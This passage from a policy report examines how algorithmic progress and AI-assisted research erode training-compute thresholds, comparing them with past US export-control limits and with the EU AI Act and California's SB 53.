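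*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their employers were paying for large runs. Under a long-lasting cap, they might look for methods that make better use of small ones. The compute needed for a given capability would then fall faster than past small-scale trends imply, and the cap would lose some of its effect because of the research it encouraged.

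*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that most progress at the frontier came from compute, which grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while methods that all developers share improved efficiency by a factor of only 7.5. It also finds that technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier, where the work of Gundlach and colleagues suggests they would be smaller. The two results may be compatible, because a model well below today's frontier is still far larger than one with 29 million parameters. Developers also differ by up to a factor of 61 in the compute they need for the same capability. This is more than a year of progress on most estimates, so a threshold based on a typical developer would be much too high for the most efficient one.

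### What this does to a threshold of 10^26

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take this many after t years:

10^26 / g^t

The time until it takes only 10^25 is 1 / log₁₀(g) years.

| Annual factor g | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Years until 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 5.3 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 |
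| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 0.6 |

The cost in dollars falls faster than the compute needed, because chips also get cheaper. With g = 3, a capability that cost about $70 million in 2024, at Heim and Koessler's prices, would cost about $4 million two years later.

The formula probably overstates the fall over longer periods. If a method saves the most compute in large runs, its advantage shrinks as the run needed for a given capability gets smaller. Such a method also lowers the compute requirement once rather than every year. But a smooth curve doesn't show sudden drops, and a legislature that reviews its threshold every two years could miss one.

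Better methods let more developers reach an old capability and let the richest developers reach new ones. A fixed threshold works better for the new capabilities. According to Bengio and colleagues, compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If the leading developer trains with 10^26 operations now and keeps up that pace, its runs will use 2.5 × 10^27 in two years. That is far above the threshold, so the law will still cover any new capability that appears in those runs. Efficiency gains do not bring the leader's runs below the threshold, because the leader uses the gains to train a more capable model instead of running a smaller one.

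Developers who follow the leader want the capabilities it had two years ago. With g = 3, they can get them for about 10^25 operations, which is below the legal threshold, and many more developers can afford that much compute. The threshold therefore still covers the company that regulators already know about, but it does not cover those who catch up. This matters most for dangers that society cannot prepare for in those two years.

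This reasoning assumes that leaders do spend their savings on larger runs. Until recently that was a safe assumption.

### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, McCandlish disclosed that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 operations. These included some that advanced the frontier, so the threshold was missing leading models as well as followers' models. He added that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. According to Jiqizhixin, Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress now accounts for most of the growth in capability, so total training compute is now much less informative about a model than its pretraining loss.

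That is hard to reconcile with the finding in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that compute drives progress at the frontier. But the paper came out in February, before most of the models McCandlish had in mind, and the relative importance of compute and methods may have shifted during 2026. Outsiders' compute figures may also have been wrong all along. If researchers overestimate the compute a Claude model used, they will underestimate how good Anthropic's methods are, and every estimate of g that includes the model will be too low.

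His statement gave no figure for any model, and "most" allows for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted McCandlish's clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning, which removes one possible loophole. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public clues, replied that the statement is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. He guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 and that the methods Anthropic developed later in the year save a factor of 3. If so, a new model as capable as Fable 5 would need about 10^26, the legal threshold.

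The figure also covers only single training runs, not experiments, and it does not show whether a smaller Claude model learned from the outputs of a larger one that did exceed 10^26. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, because it has since June called for a lower legal threshold, and these figures support that position. The statement is still credible, because Anthropic knows its own compute better than any outsider does, and independent assessors could easily detect a false claim once they have access to its records.

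Plan A, a proposal for slowing AI, would make new training methods public on the theory that governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. BackslashN was pessimistic about treaties because, if frontier models need less compute than the plan's drafters thought, smaller unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter added that secret projects would be easier to run, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the truly dangerous abilities take, which McCandlish did not address.

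### Learning from less data

Compute efficiency describes how many operations a system needs, and sample efficiency describes how much it learns from a given amount of data. The two can move in opposite directions, as they did with the improved division of compute between model size and data that Gundlach and colleagues studied. Early advice was to put most extra compute into larger models and add data more slowly. Later experiments showed that developers should increase both equally. Models then learned more per operation but were trained on more text. A developer who is short of data can do the reverse and use extra compute to train a larger model or to train on the same text several times.

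People learn from far less data than language models do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by adolescence, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 300,000 times as many. This comparison somewhat overstates the child's advantage, because children also learn from sight, touch and their own experiments.

The gap in compute is much smaller. A common but very rough estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, or about 6 × 10^23 over twenty years. That is about 15 times less than the pretraining of DeepSeek-V4-Pro took. The brain estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, so the model might have used 1,500 times as much compute as the brain, or less than the brain. A machine that matched human sample efficiency, and so needed only as much text as a child does, might therefore still need a data centre to learn from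 it.

Recent evidence of better sample efficiency is weak. Jiqizhixin reports that Anthropic's pretraining loss, after staying flat at 0.279, had fallen to 0.250 by April 2026 and to 0.225 in an unreleased model in November. The models could be learning more from each token, but they could equally have been trained on more or better text, and the loss alone doesn't show which. Forethought cites a paper on data filtering which found that removing poor text helps in small runs but hurts in large ones. This suggests that large models can learn something even from bad data, but only by using more compute.

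Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn in the way the brain does, thinks a different kind of system could break this pattern. He argues that the brain's learning method reaches human ability with little data and modest computation, and that today's language models do not use it. If researchers find that method, he expects a small group with ordinary hardware to go quickly from unimpressive results to a system more capable than people. A regulator watching for large training runs would probably not detect the group's work.

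Critics of such comparisons say that a child does not start from zero, because evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. The usual answer is that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to store what an adult knows, so evolution must have passed on mostly a compact way of learning. That seems right, but finding a compact method can still take a very long search.

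A different reply to Byrnes comes from the history of the transformer, the most important new design of the past decade. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes only about a fifth of the gains to it on a logarithmic scale, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. In the Gundlach experiments, its advantage was small at first and grew with compute. A successor that behaved similarly would most benefit whoever had the most chips, and it would appear in large training runs, where regulators could see it. Byrnes's supporters can fairly respond that the transformer was a better neural network for the same task of predicting text, so its history is weak evidence about a method that learns differently.

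Barnett calls very efficient new paradigms "more speculative" than steady progress, but accepts that one could make training thresholds obsolete. There is no good way to estimate how likely this is. Scher and colleagues warned that a gradually falling threshold could not keep up with such a jump in efficiency.

### Whether better methods need compute to find

If discovering new methods takes a lot of compute, limits on compute also slow the rate at which compute thresholds become outdated. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much compute each team had used to develop them.

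Many of these innovations took little compute to develop. All the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a machine with eight chips. That is 2.5 million times less than 10^26 operations, and 250 times less than the level at which the MIRI draft would start to require approval. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training at all, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Some of these, such as a method for spreading a model across a large cluster, did need many chips at once.

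Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under various limits. Limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. He concludes that "compute caps alone are unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress", and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

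These estimates leave out everything companies keep secret, the later work of checking that a method still helps in a large model, and failed experiments, which papers rarely report. The omissions make research appear to need less compute than it does. But the compute researchers used can also overstate what they needed, because they would have used it more carefully if they'd had less.

The compute used for research innovations that needed substantial training grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If this continues, the typical one will take 10^24 operations by 2028, which is the size of run that the MIRI draft would ban. A cap that would have had little effect on research in 2017 could therefore soon affect research more.

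Gundlach's result strengthens that expectation. A small team may be able to invent a method with little compute, but if the method's advantage appears only at scale, it takes a large run to show that it is better than its rivals. The transformer was an exception, because its advantage was already visible at 10^19 operations. The need for large test runs also explains why a company can train its final models below 10^26 operations and still need an enormous amount of compute overall, as Kaplan says Anthropic does. Regulators may learn more about who is likely to find the next method from total computing capacity than from the number of operations in each run.

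### AI systems as researchers

The estimates so far describe research done mainly by people, but AI now contributes to research too. From August to October 2026, METR placed staff inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's work. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the result.

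METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the company's capability index, the growth rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the ratio fell to 1.4.

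METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. AI could not yet make the most important advances in model training on its own. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the coming year.

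Evidence on coding supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Research output may not have risen eightfold, but Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, found that every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

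If capability improves twice as fast, g much more than doubles. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, the frontier rose by 0.55 a year, with about 0.30 from better methods and 0.25 from extra compute. If the total doubles to 1.10 and the contribution of compute stays the same, methods must supply 0.85, and g becomes e^(0.85/0.168), or about 150. If the pace instead rises by METR's lower factor of 1.4, g is about 22. This is only an illustration, since it applies a slope from Llama models to a different company's models and counts gains from inference as better methods. But it shows why an annual factor of 60 is not absurd, and why a small disagreement about the speed of progress becomes a very large one about how long a threshold will last.

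The pace may increase again. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing.

A regulator adjusting a threshold to the true rate would need figures that only the companies have. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how they divide their compute. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute, but Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment midway. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, because it could help other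 developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, that evidence included the estimates of algorithmic progress.

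## What happened to numerical limits in export control

Governments have had to adjust legal limits to fast-moving technology before, most often in export control. Export control laws require a company to get a licence before it sells certain goods abroad, usually goods with both civilian and military uses. US officials have long written numerical technical limits into the rules to decide which computers, encryption products and chips need a licence. These limits are the closest precedent for a compute threshold.

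### High-performance computers

In the 1990s the United States rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of speed that exporters calculated from a machine's design. From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. Sales to Western Europe and Japan (tier 1) needed no licence, and sales to countries such as Iran and Libya (tier 4) were essentially prohibited. Most of the arguments were about tier 3, which comprised about fifty countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel.

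| Date announced or in force | Tier 3 limit, in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 | 6,500 and 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 and 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (2002) that the limit had been revised seven times since 1993. Together, the revisions raised it almost a thousandfold.

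The President could change the limit, but a law of November 1997 required a report to Congress justifying each change for the more sensitive countries. The report had to assess whether other countries already sold computers between the old and new limits, list every military use of such computers, and explain what those uses would mean for US security. The law also required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping certain computers. The licence limit rose to 28,000 in August 2000, but the notification level stayed at 12,500 until the following February.

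In practice, officials set the limit by forecasting the market. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes how they chose 28,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers expected to sell eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS by early 2001, and officials thought computers sold so widely would be impossible to control, so they set the limit slightly higher. An earlier government-sponsored study had found 172 military applications running on computers below the new limit, but the report to Congress mentioned only 22 of them.

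The forecasts behind the next increase were worse. In August 2001 an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, asked for a higher limit, and about five months later the President announced one of 190,000. The justification was that ten named companies would soon sell servers with 32 Itanium processors, which came close to that speed. When GAO contacted the ten companies in 2002, only Unisys was making one. Commerce officials said they had not done a formal study of foreign supply because industry had made its case informally.

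Meanwhile, engineers had learned to connect ordinary computers into clusters. By May 1999, clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that the President set the following year. Every machine in such a cluster could be below the limit. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". Raising the limit to 70,000 would not have solved this problem, because a buyer could have clustered faster machines. MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single computer's performance, because it depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and ignored, for example, how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory.

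Officials disagreed about how much clusters mattered. The State Department argued that they made high-performance computers impossible to control. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster did not match a single machine with the same rating, and experts at Los Alamos had told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. GAO complained in 2002 that the higher limit would let countries buy computers they had struggled to build. Clusters had therefore greatly weakened the control but probably had not made it worthless.

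The replacement came in April 2006, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, writes US export rules. Its new metric, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only high-precision floating-point operations and gives them a weight:

adjusted performance = weight × trillions of operations per second

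The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, specialised designs that the bureau considered most important for national security, and 0.3 for other processors. The new limit was 0.75, so a vector computer needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and a cluster of ordinary processors needed one above 2.5 trillion. The bureau chose 0.75 partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary machines already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers.

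Experts had suggested alternatives to MTOPS since 1999. The government reviewed them in 2004 and proposed the new formula in April 2005 to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinates export controls. The group agreed that December. Changing the metric took about seven years, compared with about five months to change the number in 2001. GAO still found the President's justification for the new limit incomplete, and later rules raised the limit again.

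The 2006 rule also shows how hard it is to keep numbers up to date. One section on licence procedures referred to computers of 500 MTOPS, and the bureau admitted it had repeatedly overlooked this figure when it raised the main limit. Another control, for countries linked to terrorism, still began at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386, a chip from 1985. Lawmakers who copy a compute threshold into several laws will have the same problem, since each copy needs its own amendment.

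### Encryption keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. An n-bit key has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. From 1992, US software companies could get quick approval to export products with keys of up to 40 bits. The government treated stronger encryption as a weapon and usually refused permission to export it, because it wanted foreigners to use keys that its intelligence agencies could break.

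Others could soon break 40-bit keys too. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used spare time on about 120 computers over eight days to find the 40-bit key protecting a message sent with Netscape's web browser. At the end of 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial encryption under the Commerce Department's rules and let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key.

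The Data Encryption Standard, the US government's own cipher, used 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possible values as 40-bit keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine tried about 90 billion keys a second, fast enough to search all 40-bit keys in about 12 seconds. In September, after 56-bit encryption had already been broken, the administration announced that companies could export 56-bit products without promising key recovery.

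In January 2000 the Commerce Department stopped restricting most encryption exports by key length. After a one-time technical review, companies could sell encryption of any strength to non-government buyers in nearly every country, and could sell ordinary retail products to foreign governments too. The executive branch made all these changes itself, under pressure from bills in Congress, lawsuits and complaints from software companies. The January 2000 change came about eight years after the 40-bit arrangement.

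Key length was a better metric than MTOPS because, for a well-designed cipher, it directly measures how much work an attacker must do. But the limit had to keep keys short enough for US agencies to break while leaving them long enough to protect customers from criminals and other governments. As computing became cheaper, no key length could meet both requirements, and foreign companies were ready to sell stronger products.

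US rules still use the 56-bit limit to define which products count as controlled encryption, but products above it now mostly face reviews, reports and restrictions on certain buyers. A legislature could do the same with a compute threshold. If 10^26 operations becomes an ordinary amount of computation for training a model, the legislature could keep the number but replace safety testing with a short notice to the government.

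The old limits also left weak encryption in products. In 2015, fifteen years after regulators dropped the limit, security researchers found that many websites still accepted the short keys designed for 1990s exports, and that an attacker could make some modern browsers use them.

### AI chips

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both of two limits. The first was 4,800 on a measure later called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit. The second limit was 600 gigabytes a second for the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips.

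About a month later, news emerged of Nvidia's A800. It had the same processing speed as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, so it needed no licence. The H800, a similarly modified version of the faster H100, followed in 2023. Slower connections make it harder to train a model on thousands of chips, but skilled engineers can work around much of the problem. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s.

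The bureau closed this gap in October 2023. The new rule dropped the data exchange limit, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. It also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 now needed a licence if its density reached 5.92. Without the density limit, a buyer could have combined many small, efficient chips to match a large one, as engineers had done with ordinary computers in the 1990s. Exporters had to notify the government about chips just below the main limits, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

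This took a year instead of seven, mainly because the Bureau of Industry and Security could act first and take comments later. When companies asked for more time and consultation, the bureau replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a 2018 law lets it impose controls without first publishing a proposal, and that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. One company complained that only a small group of experts could understand the 2022 rule. The bureau disagreed but simplified the calculations.

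Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 was just below 2,400, where the band for less powerful chips started. The H20 was much slower than the H100 at the calculations used in training, but its memory supplied data faster, and the speed of memory often limits a model's speed at inference. A limit based on processing speed therefore did not cover a chip that was well suited to running reasoning models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, and in July it reversed course.

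In January 2026 the Commerce Department moved applications to sell chips such as the Nvidia H200 to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit. The new policy relied on conditions that had little to do with a chip's speed. Under the text published for the Federal Register, a maker could ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it shipped to customers in the United States, and the buyer had to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

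### Remote access

A company that can't buy a chip may still be able to rent one. In 2009 the bureau advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a data centre in a third country could therefore let Chinese companies use chips that exporters needed a licence to send them. The October 2022 rule and its 2023 revision did not close this gap.

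On 16 November 2026 the government released a rule to close the gap, and it took effect three days later. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment. The bureau published the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never seen this happen before.

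The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. The limit is an aggregate TPP of 12 million. The rule also applies to chips already delivered if the data centre later takes on such customers. Centres that served such customers before the rule came out have 90 days to get a licence. A separate part of the rule requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but US companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

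An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so a TPP of 12 million equals about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent of full speed, these would need about a year to perform 10^25 training operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. A Chinese company could therefore rent just under the limit and pretrain a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about a year.

Such a company might also rent from several centres. The rule is meant to prevent this by adding up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole, including over digital links. In 2023, by contrast, the bureau defined a supercomputer partly by its size, as a system with at least 100 high-precision petaflops (10^17 operations a second) in no more than 41,600 cubic feet,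 and excluded computers connected over long distances through the internet. The 2026 definition comes closer to covering distributed training, but a customer could still rent from unrelated operators and connect the centres itself. Whether the rule covers that arrangement may depend on what each operator knows.

One clear advantage of the new limit over a training threshold is that a company gains nothing by moving computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning or inference, because the limit applies to capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the aim as restricting computing power for "training or running" advanced models. However, the limit exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. To apply the exemption, somebody has to know what a customer is doing with the chips,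 which the customer may be able to disguise.

The same document formally abolishes the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which included the first export control on model weights. The government had never enforced that rule.

### How far the comparison with training compute goes

In all the hardware cases, a limit on single items failed when buyers could combine the items or gain access to them in another way. Limits on training compute have the same weakness, because developers can divide a model's training among themselves or distil a larger model. Counting cumulative compute is equivalent to counting linked data centres.

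The cases also suggest that replacing a metric takes longer than changing a number. An agency with the necessary powers can change a number in a few months. A new metric took a year when the bureau could act alone, and about seven years when officials had to agree on a formula at home and then with other governments. If algorithmic progress has made 10^26 operations a poor indicator of the frontier, agreeing on a replacement will probably take much longer than lowering the number.

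Companies' behaviour may differ more between export controls and training-compute thresholds. Nvidia could lose billions of dollars in sales if a chip required a licence, so redesigning the chip to avoid the requirement was worthwhile. Developers have no comparable incentive to stay below a compute threshold that imposes only light obligations, but a ban on training above it would create one.

Chip speed is also easier to verify than training compute. A chip's maker publishes its speed and a buyer can test it, whereas figures for training compute come mostly from developers. Even with hardware that anyone could inspect, officials in 2001 relied on the industry's forecasts and got them wrong.

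The comparison is weakest on whether limits should rise or fall. Export controls are meant to deny goods to a buyer, and limits on computers rose when the controls could no longer do that. A 1979 law used the term "foreign availability" for cases where controlled countries could get enough goods of comparable quality elsewhere to make a control ineffective. In those cases, refusing a licence cost US companies sales and achieved little. Encryption limits rose for much the same reason. The government tightened limits on AI chips in 2023, then relaxed them for some chips in January 2026.

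In AI safety, wide availability can be a reason to regulate more, because a dangerous capability is a greater threat when many developers can produce it. The threshold then has to fall to keep covering that capability, even though larger training runs and cheaper chips are reasons to raise it. Officials who raised export limits on computers in the 1990s rarely faced pressure to lower them.

The government also heard mainly from computer manufacturers. They lost sales when a limit was too low, so they asked for a higher one and usually got it. When a limit was too high, as with the A800, the government had to discover this itself, but it had a national security agency with a strong interest in doing so. AI developers have little reason to complain about a compute threshold that is too high, but Anthropic has called for a lower one, which puts a kind of industry pressure on legislators that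 was largely missing from the debate over MTOPS.

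## Efforts to revise compute thresholds in Europe and the United States

Export control officials have been revising numerical limits for decades, but AI regulators have almost no practice at it. The EU chose its threshold of 10^25 training operations in late 2023, and California adopted 10^26 in 2025. Neither threshold appears to have changed since, although governments, companies and researchers have called for changes to both. In Europe most of the pressure is to raise the threshold, while in the United States Anthropic wants to lower it.

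### How the European threshold works

Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission can make its decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

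If a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the law presumes that it meets the first condition, high-impact capabilities, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence. Capability therefore remains the legal test, while compute determines who bears the burden of proof. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities".

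When the Commission designates a model by decision, it uses a list of criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or substitutes for it such as cost, time and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools;
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users have access;
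- the number of registered end users.

The first three could go out of date for the same reasons as the threshold. The last two do not depend on how a model is trained, so they would still work after a change of paradigm. However, they measure popularity and could miss a dangerous model with few users.

Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

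The Commission's 2025 guidelines explained the threshold without changing it. They list what counts towards the total compute and define when a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself. This normally happens when the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the second company would have to add more than 10^25. Ordinary fine-tuning takes only around 1 per cent of the original compute.

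The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which it adopts itself under a power in the original law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. On paper, this is close to what Bennett Moses recommends, a general law with an expert body that keeps the details up to date.

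### Calls for a higher number in Europe

There has been a long debate about whether the Commission should use this power. In July 2025, the regulatory news service MLex reported that the Commission would brief member states in September on plans to update the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, supported a revision together with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. If rebuttal were quick and cheap, a threshold that was too low would do little damage, because the makers of harmless models could soon leave the category.

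Nine months later, the Commission still had not committed. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier and that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. He presented the issue as a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable for companies.

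The number of models above the threshold is uncertain because many developers do not publish how much compute they use. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), a second-hand report on a compliance website, put Epoch AI's count at more than 30 in May 2026.

Since then, the EU has amended the AI Act without changing the compute threshold. The amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists eight main changes, including later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and stronger enforcement powers for the Commission's AI Office. None of the eight sets a new compute threshold. The package also extends some relief for small businesses, such as simpler documentation and lower caps on penalties, to companies with fewer than 750 employees. Lawmakers therefore responded to complaints about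 the burden on smaller firms by basing relief on company size rather than changing the compute threshold.

The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on the 10^25 FLOP threshold either. This delay weakens the case for flexible rule-making. In 2001, US officials took about five months to raise an export limit after industry asked them to, whereas the Commission has discussed its threshold for well over a year.

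The delay may have done some good, though. If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26 in 2025, then by McCandlish's account most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, would have fallen outside the presumption. They could still have met the capability test, but the Commission would have had to gather evidence and argue the case for each model instead of relying on the presumption.

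Raising the threshold would also limit the regulator's caseload only briefly. Epoch AI projects that about 30 models will have passed 10^26 by the start of 2027, roughly the number that had reportedly passed 10^25 in May 2026. If that projection is right, a tenfold increase would delay the growth in caseload by less than a year. If McCandlish's disclosure means the projection is too high, the delay would be longer, but only because more frontier models would fall outside the presumption.

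### California's definition

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It sets the same compute threshold as SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, but imposes much lighter duties.

The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

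According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. They must send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

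| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 10^25 floating-point operations | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations |
| Legal effect | Presumption of high-impact capabilities | Part of the definition of a frontier model |
| Company size | Does not affect the classification | Extra duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Capable model below the number | Can still qualify, or the Commission can designate it | No duty to report; the law only encourages incident reports |
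| Who can change the number | The Commission, unless Parliament or the governments object | The legislature, after annual recommendations |

An outdated compute threshold does more harm in California than in Europe. Under SB 53, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is, and no official can classify it as one.

The definition of a developer has another gap. It covers a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. If two companies split a model's training, the model can exceed 10^26 operations even though, on a literal reading, neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. Counting the model's cumulative compute does not close this gap if the law counts each developer's share separately.

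### The power that SB 53 lost

SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition of a covered model by regulation every year. SB 53 initially included a similar power. Its July 2025 version would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a "large developer" through rulemaking, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Legislators removed that power in September 2025, in amendments meant to address objections to the bill. The same amendments raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, a change that became important a year later.

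SB 53 has an annual review instead of rulemaking. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Under the statute, the department should prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts and outsiders can verify. These criteria favour a compute threshold or a revenue test over a capability test, even if a capability test would identify dangerous models more accurately.

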